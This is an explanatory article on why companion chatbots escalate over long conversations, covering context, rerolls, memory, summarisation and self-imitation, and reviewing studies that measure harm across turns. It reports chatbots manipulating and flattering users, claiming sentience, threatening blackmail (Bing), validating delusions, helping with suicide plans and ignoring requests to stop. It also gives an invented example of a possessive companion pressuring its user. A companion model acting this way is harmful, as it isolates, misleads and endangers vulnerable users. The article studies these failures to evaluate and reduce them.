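# How companion chatbots escalate over long conversations: rerolled replies, memory and the model's own earlier turns

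## What does a companion chatbot read before each reply, and how can its behaviour escalate?

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to as a friend, a romantic partner or a recurring character. Some companions run on dedicated apps, such as Replika, which gives each user one character to customise, and Character.AI, which lets users write characters and publish them for others. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Other companions are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that a user treats as a friend or partner. Nearly all companions now rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next.

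A companion chatbot that starts out as a cheerful friend may, a few hundred messages later, complain about the user's other friendships, turn every topic towards sex, agree that the neighbours are spying or encourage something dangerous. This can happen even if no engineer has changed the model, because the text the model reads before each reply has changed.

### What the model reads

Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users of the company's Claude models, distinguishes two sources of a reply. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training has set, and the context is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply. The weights do not change during a chat. A companion that seems to have grown fonder of someone since Monday still has the same weights, unless the company has replaced the model. The model also has no memory of its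 own of the last exchange, so the app sends the whole context again each time the user sends a message.

Most of that text comes from sources other than the user's newest message. *Prompts*, part of the documentation for the widely used character-chat program SillyTavern, lists the text's parts: general instructions, a definition of the character, a description of the user's role, background on the fictional world, summaries of past conversation, the previous messages and the new one, sometimes followed by final instructions.

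The persona prompt is the set of hidden instructions that tells the model which character to play. It can be very short. Character.AI requires only a name and a greeting from the creator, and a longer description and definition are optional. The greeting usually opens the chat, so the creator, not the model, often writes the character's first line. For Chai, another companion app, Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained* divides a character into a name, a persona and an example conversation that shows how the character talks.

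Some apps add persistent memory, which means the system saves notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, and on Thursday a note of it is in the context of a new chat before the user types anything. The rest of the context is the transcript, which consists of the user's messages and the model's replies so far. Each message or reply is one turn.

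### How the context becomes a reply

The model computes, for the text it has been given, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so the companion's reply at turn t is itself a random draw:

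`r_t ~ p(r | persona, memory, transcript)`

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". The app then adds the reply to the transcript, the user answers, and the next draw comes from a distribution conditioned on the longer text:

`new transcript = old transcript + kept reply + user's next message`

The reply has to be a "kept" one because most chat interfaces let the user reroll (also called regenerate, retry or swipe), which means asking for another reply to the same message. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain rerolls. Suppose a chatbot has "thought of" an object, answered a string of yes-or-no questions and then named the object. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. This can happen because the chatbot never chose an object and each reply is drawn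 from a spread of possible continuations. SillyTavern's *Chatting* describes a panel that shows part of this spread by listing the alternatives for each token in a reply, with their probabilities.

According to Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), a guide for chat interface designers, a reroll replaces the old reply with a new one and leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. The text the model reads next therefore doesn't include the rejected reply.

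The loop also shrinks the persona prompt's share of the context. After forty messages of 150 tokens each, a 500-token persona prompt makes up about 8 per cent of the text. Share of text is not the same as influence, but SillyTavern warns users that rewriting the main instructions has only a limited effect once a chat has a history, because the model picks up events, relationships and writing style from the earlier messages. This is practitioners' advice rather than a measurement, but it agrees with Shanahan and colleagues' account, in which the conversation leaves the brief opening description "extended and/or overwritten", so that a user can coax the chatbot into a quite different role, deliberately or without noticing. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 produced declarations of love and threats of blackmail that Microsoft had not intended.

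### An invented exchange

Maya uses an app whose persona prompt describes the chatbot, Rowan, as a warm, funny friend who loves hearing about her day and always takes her side. The prompt does not mention jealousy. On Friday she writes that she is going to a birthday party the next evening, and Rowan asks what present she has bought.

Maya adds that she probably won't be around to chat. The model replies, "Have a great time, I want the full report on Sunday." She finds this a bit flat and presses reroll. The new reply reads, "A whole Saturday without you? I'll be counting the hours." She likes this one and keeps it. Both replies were drawn from the same distribution, but only the second becomes part of the transcript.

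Maya teasingly asks whether Rowan is jealous. A joke would have been a natural answer if the cheerful goodbye had stayed in the transcript, but after the line about counting the hours, "Maybe a little. I like having you to myself" fits better. The earlier reply influences this one through self-imitation, a model's tendency to continue in the style and direction of its own earlier replies. That night the app saves a note that Rowan gets jealous when Maya goes out and that she finds it sweet.

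On Wednesday the user opens a new chat. The transcript is empty, but the chatbot reads the same persona prompt and its saved memory before her first message. She mentions that Tom from work has suggested lunch, and the chatbot replies, "Who's Tom? You never told me about a Tom." When she writes that it's only lunch, it answers, "You've got me to talk to." She says this is a bit much, and it replies, "If I mattered to you, you'd tell him no."

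Each step in this example is small. Maya picked the livelier of two lines and made a joke, the app wrote one note, and the model continued the text. Her own messages are also in the context, and the teasing question contributed to the escalation. The example shows how escalation could happen, but not how often it does. If the model had sampled a different reply on Wednesday, it might have been "Nice, where are you two going?", and the friendship might have returned to how it began.

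### When the transcript outgrows the context

Maya's chats are short, but longer ones eventually reach the limit on how many tokens the model can read. This limit varies widely between products. Anthropic's developer documentation lists limits of up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Character platforms may have much lower limits. JanitorAI's *Chat Memory & Context Management* puts its model's limit at around 8,000 to 9,000 tokens. Xoul.AI's *Memory & Context* lists about 12,000 for free users and 32,000 for top subscribers. If the persona and other fixed text take up 4,000 of those 12,000 tokens, the remaining 8,000 can hold about 53 messages of 150 tokens or 16 of 500.

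When a chat outgrows the context, the simplest remedy is to drop the oldest messages. According to Xoul.AI's guide, the character and the user's persona always stay in the context, and only the chat is cut. Chai keeps the persona but drops the earliest lines of the example conversation as the real chat grows, so the character's recent messages gradually replace the creator's sample of how it should talk.

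If Maya and Rowan had carried on in one long chat, the small talk about the birthday present would have been the first thing to drop out of the text the model reads. The model would then have continued a transcript in which Rowan was possessive from the start. If Maya had asked early on for no jealousy, that request would have dropped out too, unless someone had copied it into the fixed text. Cutting old messages can also reduce escalation, because an ugly stretch drops out once enough calm messages have followed it.

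Many products summarise old turns instead of dropping them. In Anthropic's version, called compaction, the app holds back the user's next message when the context nears its limit, asks the model to summarise the conversation and replaces the original turns with the summary. This can lose details, and SillyTavern's *Summarize* warns that automatic summaries may also contain invented ones. JanitorAI advises users to request recaps themselves, including changes in the relationship, and to reuse them as memory under headings such as "Relationship Dynamic". Such summaries are short and flat by design, so a shared joke about jealousy can be recorded as "Rowan is jealous", which the model then treats as a fact about the character.

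### What counts as escalation

A companion escalates when, over successive turns, its replies become more intense or harmful than its own earlier ones. Usually the probability distribution over possible replies has shifted, so that a line like "you'd tell him no", which was very improbable on Friday, is likely by Wednesday. Rerolls can also make the replies the user keeps more intense before the distribution has shifted much.

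A single bad reply is not escalation if the replies after it are as mild as before. Each reply is a random draw, so even a mild companion will occasionally produce something vile. That reply may still hurt the person who reads it. If it stays in the transcript, it may also start an escalation, which is why SillyTavern's guidance is to regenerate an unwanted reply instead of carrying on as if it were fine.

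Some characters are abusive from the first message because someone wrote them that way. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Character.AI description of a man who is "extremely overprotective of those he loves and possessive, bordering on obsession". Such descriptions show how a creator wants a character to behave, which may differ from how it does behave. If he is equally controlling at the first turn and the hundredth, the problem is the persona prompt. Ani, a companion from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a mixed case. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes her as possessive and reports that xAI's instructions call her "codependent", so her clinginess is there from the start. But xAI also intended her to escalate by becoming more sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement.

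Escalation is different from persona drift, which is a gradual move away from the character or manner the model was trained or instructed to keep. A companion like Ani, which becomes more explicit on a schedule set by its developer, is escalating but not drifting. Drift can also happen without escalation, as when a chatbot playing a fiery pirate gradually becomes a polite assistant.

A story that the user wants to grow darker is harder to classify. Many of the Character.AI users in Kieserman and colleagues' material want something close to romantic fiction, often with violence or unequal power in the plot, and in such a story the tenth scene should be more menacing than the first. Scored on intensity alone, it would look just like Rowan, but here the user asked for the direction, treats the result as fiction and can reverse it. A transcript does not always show this. Namvarpour, Chang and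 Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, describe "unwanted romantic or sexual role drift", and often only the user can tell whether a change was unwanted. The clearest sign in the text is that the user asks to stop or slow down and the chatbot ignores the request. From then on, the user is no longer agreeing to the darker story, whatever they set up at the start.

### Why a test of one message cannot detect it

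A one-message test gives the model a prompt, scores the reply and stops. In the notation above, it samples the distribution at the first turn, when the transcript is almost empty. Repeating the test a thousand times would show very well how the companion answers an opening message, but not how it answers the sixtieth, because that reply depends on text the test never produced. Rowan would easily pass such a test. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) raises this problem with companies' pre-release checks, which can miss failures because they treat each prompt in isolation.

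A score for one late reply can't show escalation, because a character who makes a threat at turn sixty may also have made threats at turn one. A test for escalation needs scores for several replies in order, including the early, harmless ones.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) supplements its opening-message test with real chats of two to five turns, selected so that the first violation comes after the opening turn. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) pair the companion with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human. They run the same 1,300 combinations of user, character and scenario at four lengths, with one, three, five or seven companion replies. A judging model marks violations so that the researchers can find the first one. Two features of this design affect how to interpret the results. The researchers generate a fresh set of dialogues for each length rather than measuring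 one conversation four times. Also, unlike Maya, the simulated user is instructed to press for a particular kind of harm.

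## Does chatbot behaviour get worse as conversations grow longer?

In simulated conversations of up to ten exchanges, chatbots on average behave worse towards the end than at the start. But some conversations stay safe, and others get worse and then recover. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages. The closest study of them covers people who reported harm, and it can't show whether the length or the harmful behaviour came first.

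### The chat logs of 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They found the users through a survey and the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067.

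The researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for codes about harm.

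People checked 560 of these labels, and the model agreed with the human majority on 78 per cent of them. It rarely missed a match, but people rejected 116 of the 299 matches it found. Agreement varied a lot by code. The model and the human majority agreed in 19 of 20 cases on chatbots' romantic messages and claims to sentience, but barely more often than chance on their expressions of platonic affinity. The main findings about length concern romance and sentience, where the labels are more reliable, although 20 messages per code is a small sample.

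Several of the logs show what most readers would call escalation. One user began by asking for career advice, but the conversations later turned to spiritual life and romance, and the user started planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after it wrote love letters. These cases can't show how often practical or creative conversations change in this way, because the researchers looked for people for whom things had gone wrong.

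### What the regression measures

To relate content to length across all the logs, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each code, with every message as a data point:

`log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error`

Because the outcome is a logarithm, e raised to the power β₁ is the ratio of how much conversation remains after a message with the code to how much remains after a message without it, at the same relative point in their conversations. The ratio is above two for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. The rest of the conversation is also longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, claims sentience or tells the user that their ideas have grand significance.

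The regression does not establish that romance came first and length followed, although the paper concludes that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations". It controls for the fraction of the conversation completed, not for the number of messages so far. In an invented example, one conversation has 20 messages and no romance, and another has 1,000 messages, with romance beginning at message 500. At the halfway point, the short one has 10 messages left and the long one has 500. The romantic conversation has 50 times as many messages left, yet the romance began only after 499 messages of ordinary talk. The comparison at the halfway point would look the same if romance had begun at message 5 and persuaded the user to stay.

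A message at fraction f of a conversation of length L has L(1 − f) messages after it, so when f is fixed, comparing the number of messages remaining is the same as comparing total lengths. The finding is therefore that romantic messages appear in longer conversations. Romance may keep people talking, long conversations may produce romance, or both.

The association could also arise without either one causing the other. The regression has no term for the individual user, so someone who enjoys both romantic role-play and very long sessions will produce it anyway. Three users account for 57 per cent of messages. The error bars allow for repeated messages from the same person, but this doesn't remove the differences between people. The abstract is more cautious than the conclusion. It says that romance and sentience claims "could promote or result from user over-engagement" and that safeguards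 may degrade over many turns.

The order of events is clearer over a few messages. Within three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is good evidence that romantic talk prompts more romantic talk, but not that there is a trend over hundreds of messages, since the chatbot might respond this way as readily at message 4 as at message 4,000.

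Of the fourteen users who supplied more than one conversation, twelve had their longest in the first half of their history, so the conversations did not simply get longer over the months.

The sample limits what anyone can infer about other users and other chatbots. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study's rates do not measure how common delusional conversations are. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, accounts for 81 per cent of the messages whose model is known, and GPT-5 for 12 per cent. An effect of length in these logs could therefore be partly specific to GPT-4o.

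The paper also gives inconsistent counts of users who expressed romantic interest. The count is 19 of 19 in the results section but 15 of 19 in the policy recommendations. A table gives 79 per cent, or 15 users, for those with at least five such messages. The counts would be consistent if all 19 users wrote at least one romantic message and 15 wrote five or more. The lower count is probably safer to use, because a single message could easily have been mislabelled.

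### The first few exchanges

The multi-turn part of *EUDAIMONIA* uses much shorter conversations, but from a broader group of people. Its 229 chats come from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In each chat, the chatbot first breaks a rule after its opening reply. The rules forbid behaviour such as unsolicited flattery, claims to have emotions and tactics for prolonging the chat.

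Sixteen models then answered the users' messages. The test used prefilling, which means starting a model from an existing conversation. The earlier replies were always ChatGPT's, so the comparison between models is fair, but the test can't show how a model's own replies would have changed the conversation.

Fifteen of the models had also taken the opening-message test. All fifteen broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages. The share rose from 32 to 39 per cent for Grok-4.7, the best of them, and from 62 to 91 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

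Part of this increase comes from how the conversations were chosen. Each was included because a later message had already drawn a bad reply from ChatGPT, so those messages are likely to be difficult for other models too. A conversation also gives a model several chances to break the same rule. On opening messages, Grok-4.7 broke 13.8 per cent of the rules checked. If that chance stayed constant and replies were independent, it would break a given rule at least once in two replies about 26 per cent of the time. Over whole conversations, which average 2.4 replies, it broke 20.1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the mix of rules differs and replies in one conversation are not independent, but it shows that the chance of a violation per reply need not have risen.

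A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative because it follows conversations one exchange at a time. The researchers paired 90 opening messages with first replies from three older models, then had a simulated user, given no information about the rules, continue each conversation for three more exchanges. When the first reply broke a rule, the violation rate was 69.1, 67.4 and 67.5 per cent in the second, third and fourth replies. When the first reply broke no rules, the rate rose from 25.6 per cent in the second reply to 31.5 per cent in the fourth.

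When the first reply broke a rule, later replies tended to break it too, but no more often as the conversation went on, while conversations that began with a clean reply got slightly worse. The initial jump from zero to 25.6 per cent does not by itself show deterioration, because a model that breaks a rule a third of the time will often produce a clean first reply by luck and then return to its usual rate. The six-point rise after that is better evidence of worsening, but it is small and covers only two further exchanges. The measure also counts only how often a model breaks a rule, not how badly, so it would miss a chatbot that moved from mild flattery to extravagant praise.

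### A clinical audit of ten exchanges

The clearest evidence that behaviour worsens with length comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six things a user might want from the conversation, such as confirmation of a belief or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Each simulated user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total. The conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, with a median of eight.

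Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge, rating the chatbot's behaviour in each exchange from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). It saw each exchange without the conversation before it, a sensible precaution because a judge that had just read nine alarming exchanges might rate the tenth more harshly. Its ratings agreed moderately with those of 27 doctors (a correlation of 0.49), slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another (0.41).

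Concerning behaviour rose overall as the number of exchanges increased. The rise was steepest for simulated users with mania or psychosis and more gradual for those with the other three vulnerabilities. The rise also started earlier and was sharper when the user sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted it to glorify their condition.

This rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 517.73, p < 0.001), but the test does not measure how steep it is. The way the conversations ended could have contributed to the rise. The simulated user stopped as soon as it judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, so the last exchange will often be the worst one. When the researchers continued 766 conversations to the full ten exchanges, the average score for a whole conversation increased by only 0.23 points, and 83.5 per cent of the conversations kept the same general shape, so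 the stopping rule probably does not explain the main result. The exact F value is less trustworthy, because the test has 7,289 degrees of freedom and the dataset has only 6,329 exchanges. The test may include scores that the researchers filled in after a conversation had stopped, as they did for another analysis.

That other analysis sorted the conversations into four groups by how their scores changed over time. Low-risk conversations showed almost no rise. In the gradual-escalation group, concerning behaviour built up over successive exchanges. In the early-escalation group, it appeared just after the first exchange and stayed high. In the recovery group, it rose and then fell.

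Only gradual escalation matches the usual picture of a chatbot that gets steadily worse. When a chatbot fails almost at once and keeps failing, a longer conversation exposes the user to more harm, but the chatbot's behaviour isn't getting much worse. The groups also overlap. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for clearly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.32. Four groups was the best of the options tried, but many conversations must fall between them.

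Scores varied widely between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on the ten-point scale, almost the lowest possible score. Because the same model was also playing the user, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and Claude's average was still only 1.9. Grok-4 had the highest scores. Language models therefore don't inevitably get worse over ten exchanges, even when the user is trying to make them worse.

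These simulated users had instructions to plan messages that were likely to draw out a failure, so they could press harder as the conversation continued. A rise over ten exchanges therefore combines the effects of a longer transcript and more pressure. The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy adults who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots scored significantly lower with them.

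One experiment in the audit held length constant. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7, replaced it with a calmer version, and compared how the conversation continued from each. The next reply was less concerning in the calmer branch, and over five further exchanges the difference averaged about 0.41 points, with no clear sign of shrinking. Both branches were equally long at every comparison, so the content of the transcript must have made the difference. Rewriting the user's message just before the bad reply also made that reply safer. These results suggest that length matters largely because a longer transcript has had more chances to accumulate messages that make later replies worse.

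### A worsening crisis is a different variable

In a real conversation, the user changes as the transcript grows. Someone who mentions feeling low in the tenth message may be describing a plan to end their life by the three-hundredth. If the chatbot handles the later message badly, this could be because its context now contains 290 more messages, or because it would have handled that message badly at any point.

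At a fixed conversation length, the share of harmful replies can vary greatly with what the user says. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, simulated users with various psychological problems talked to Replika through 25 risky scenarios, each capped at 15 turns. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2 per cent were harmful, and a repeat of the test on Character.AI gave 35.7 per cent. Replika's rate ranged from zero in all four scenarios written for users with an anxiety disorder to 62.5 per cent when a user with an eating disorder talked about compensating for having eaten.

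The same pattern appears when the replies are grouped by the message just before them. Replika nearly always responded by supporting or mirroring the user. These replies were harmful 13.8 per cent of the time when the user had expressed a harmful belief, and 71.8 per cent of the time when the user had stated an intention to do something risky. If a conversation moves from beliefs to intentions over time, the replies will become more harmful even when the chatbot's way of responding to each kind of message stays the same.

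Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared chatbot behaviour at two stages of a suicidal crisis. They wrote six simulated users, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, each in two versions. In the ideation version, the user has passive thoughts of suicide but no plan. In the planning version, the user has a method or a time in mind. The researchers ran 960 conversations through the public interfaces of Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. A language model then counted "red flags", or instances of harmful behaviour such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging professional care or helping with a plan.

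The two versions are separate sets of 20-turn conversations. The table gives the average number of red flags per conversation for five of the chatbots.

| Chatbot | Ideation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 10.6 | 21.2 |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Replika's count tripled with no change in length. The Character.AI characters also became worse at recognising the danger. Depending on the character, they fully recognised the crisis in 62 to 88 per cent of ideation conversations but only 17 to 28 per cent of planning ones. GPT-5.5, by contrast, became safer once the danger was explicit.

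If a user's crisis deepened over a long conversation with Replika, the chatbot's safeguards would seem to weaken as the conversation grew longer, even if they had never worked for someone with a plan. GPT-5.5 responds more strongly to explicit planning, which could hide a real decline caused by length. To separate the effects of length and crisis stage, a tester would need to place the same message after a short transcript and after a long one, then repeat this with a message from a different stage of the crisis.

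Liao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison between stages, which is that the judging model may detect harm more readily when the conversation is explicitly about a plan, and the simulated user may behave differently too. A more sensitive judge could inflate the planning figures for Replika and Grok, but it would not easily explain why GPT-5.5's figure fell.

### Evidence that drift can level off

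*Drift No More?* (2025) found that a model's drift from its original goal levelled off over many turns instead of continuing to grow. The study measured this drift in artificial rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. One of its measures was KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence settled around a stable level, with some random variation, and reminding the model of its goal lowered that level. If each reply had pushed the next further in the same direction and nothing had pushed back, the divergence would have kept growing.

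A simple equation shows how this can happen. Let d be the distance from the original behaviour at a given turn:

`d(next turn) = a × d(this turn) + b + noise`

Here b is how far each turn pushes the chatbot from its original behaviour, and a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the existing distance that carries over to the next turn. The distance grows at first, but the larger it gets, the more of it disappears at each turn, so it settles around b/(1 − a). With a = 0.8 and b = 1, it settles at 5. A reminder that reduced b to 0.6 would bring it down to 3. If a were 1 or more, the drift would continue without levelling off.

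It is uncertain whether companion chats behave like this. A customer-service task has a fixed goal that counteracts drift in the conversation. A companion's persona prompt may counteract it much less, especially if it describes a character who always takes the user's side. The user may also enjoy the drift and add to it, whereas a customer who wants a refund has little reason to.

Some results from more relevant settings suggest that the behaviour levels off. In the *EUDAIMONIA* experiment with a simulated user, violations stayed near 68 per cent after a bad first reply. Liao and colleagues ran pilot conversations of 10 to 30 turns and found that most had converged by around turn 15, so they chose 20 turns for the full test. Some of this flattening could come from how behaviour is measured, because a chatbot that already scores 9 out of 10 for concern has almost no room to score higher, even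 if it goes on to say worse things.

Behaviour that plateaus can also still be bad for the user. For example, a companion chatbot might become possessive over 15 turns and then stay equally possessive for a month.

The larger gap is in conversation length. These simulated tests of harmful behaviour stop at or before 20 turns, although one experiment on language models' own replies runs to 101 turns and companies have run their own long-conversation tests. The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs has 5,067 messages. By that point the earliest messages may no longer fit in the context, and summaries or saved memories may have replaced them, so a level of harmful behaviour that looked stable at turn 15 could easily shift again.

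## Why does a model continue in the direction of its own earlier replies?

Language models are trained to predict what comes next in a text, and the best guide is usually what came before. In a chat, much of what came before is the model's own replies, so a companion that has been possessive once is more likely to be possessive again. This fits Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment, in which replacing one bad reply with a calmer version made the next replies calmer too. But imitating earlier replies doesn't by itself explain why a companion would become steadily worse.

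### How prediction becomes imitation

A model learns to predict human writing, which is fairly consistent in character and tone. A jealous husband in a novel is usually still jealous on the next page, and a letter that opens formally rarely ends in slang. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the earlier lines what sort of person is speaking. Later training turns the model into a chat assistant, but it still produces replies by predicting how the speaker in the earlier text would continue.

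This tendency is useful for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to its weights. A model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, will supply the French. A transcript can also act as a set of examples. If Rowan has sulked the last four times Maya mentioned other people, the text contains four examples of how Rowan answers, and nothing in it indicates that they were accidental.

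Early language models showed an extreme version of this by getting stuck on a single sentence. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pasted the same sentence into a model's context up to 100 times and measured how probable each of its words became. After one repetition, more than 90 per cent of the words were already more probable than on their first appearance. The probability kept rising with further repetitions, then levelled off. Even strings of random words became more probable, but the probability of ordinary sentences, which started out higher, rose faster. A model mostly writes sentences to which it already assigns a high probability, so it is especially prone to repeating itself.

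Exact loops are less common when the software draws tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Also, a companion that becomes more possessive is repeating an attitude rather than a sentence, so these results are only an analogy for escalation.

### An urn with one possessive ball

A simple urn model shows how far imitation alone could take a conversation. The urn contains 1 ball labelled "possessive" and 19 labelled "neutral". Each turn, someone draws a ball at random, and its label sets the tone of the companion's reply. They then put the ball back with another of the same label, because the reply is now in the transcript and makes similar replies more likely.

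The chance that the first reply is possessive is 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. The expected share of possessive balls after that draw is:

`1/20 × 2/21 + 19/20 × 1/21 = 21/420 = 1/20`

The same calculation applies to every later draw, so the average share of possessive balls across many conversations stays at 5 per cent, however long the conversations run.

Each conversation settles towards its own share, and the probability that this share is above x is (1 − x)¹⁹. About 14 per cent of conversations therefore settle above 10 per cent, which is twice the starting rate. About 62 per cent settle below the starting rate of 5 per cent, so the average does not change.

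Early replies matter most. If the first draw is possessive, the chance that the share of possessive replies settles above 10 per cent rises from 14 to 39 per cent. By the hundredth draw the urn holds about 120 balls, so adding one more barely changes the proportions.

If a model imitates its earlier replies in proportion to what is already in the transcript, chance variations in those replies therefore tend to persist. Two people could use the same app with the same persona prompt and end up with very different companions, although neither did anything to cause the difference. On average, though, companions would not get worse.

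The average rises only if something else pushes it up. If one neutral draw in ten adds a possessive ball instead of a neutral one, the expected share of possessive balls climbs from 5 per cent to about 20 per cent after 100 draws. In a real chat, the push could come from a user who responds warmly to clinginess, from training that favours agreement, or from rerolls in which the user keeps the most intense reply.

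A model could also imitate possessive replies more than their share of the conversation would predict. In an urn model, if drawing a possessive ball adds two more of its kind and drawing a neutral ball adds only one, the expected share of possessive balls rises with every draw. Companion chatbots would fit this model if a vivid, jealous line influenced later replies more than a bland one, which is plausible but unproven.

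The effect is different if imitation of both colours is stronger, so that the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With 1 possessive ball and 19 neutral ones, the chance of a possessive draw falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 362, and most conversations stay neutral for good. With 11 possessive balls and 9 neutral ones, the chance is 60 per cent even though only 55 per cent of the balls are possessive, so the possessive side tends to take over. A companion like this could stay mild for a long time and then change quickly after a few possessive replies occur by chance.

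Some of the escalation may come from the model itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. The debates began in much the same way, but each model's conversations moved towards its own style, whatever the topic. The paper also describes a 2025 observation by Anthropic. In more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did.

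This effect may be weaker with a human user, who is not a copy of the model. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the partners influenced each other, and some were much easier to influence than others.

### What happens when researchers change the earlier replies

Researchers test self-imitation directly by changing the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same. Most of these tests use maths, code or factual questions because the answers are easy to score.

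In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total, adding a number from a supplied list at each turn. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the models' earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, even though its length was the same. The largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors.

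Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Writing out reasoning might help a companion less because, unlike a running total, a character's next line has no correct value that the model can work out afresh. Staying consistent with earlier lines is also part of playing a character well.

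An experiment on opinions is closer to companion chat. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, asked three leading models to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their employees. With no earlier conversation, fewer than 5 per cent of answers contradicted the model's usual position. When the user stated the opposite view, 18 per cent did. When the researchers planted an earlier reply in which the model itself stated that view, the figure was 28 per cent.

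Models were therefore more likely to agree with earlier replies presented as their own than with the user. On maths and coding problems, however, a wrong suggestion from the user did slightly more damage than planted wrong answers.

Repetition usually made the effect stronger. In smaller models answering multiple-choice questions, performance fell by 10 to 42 per cent after one planted mistake and by 24 to 62 per cent after five. Repetition also made some models' replies much less varied. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question in a set from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies per question with no history, but only 8 when the transcript contained five earlier replies. GPT-4.1's count fell only from 48 to 46, so the strength of self-imitation depends on the model.

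Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the effect in real chats. They had GPT-5.2 continue 150 conversations from WildChat and used another model to flag replies that wrongly carried something over from earlier ones. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 per cent). In the most common type of error, the model kept following an earlier reply although the user had just asked for something different. A companion that stays jealous after the user asks it to stop would be a similar failure.

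The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. In the three main categories, all 96 flagged problems disappeared. Some would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, and a model can hardly carry over an error that is no longer in the text. But the conversations were as long as before, so length alone is unlikely to have caused the problems. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, which the researchers had put there. A model can evidently imitate earlier replies it didn't write, as long as they appear in the transcript as its own. Prefilling tests, including one by Anthropic, rely on this.

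The most detailed test found a smaller and less consistent effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished conversations where a simulated user had revealed a task bit by bit. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Results improved a lot when the model had to call software functions and got worse when it had to write code.

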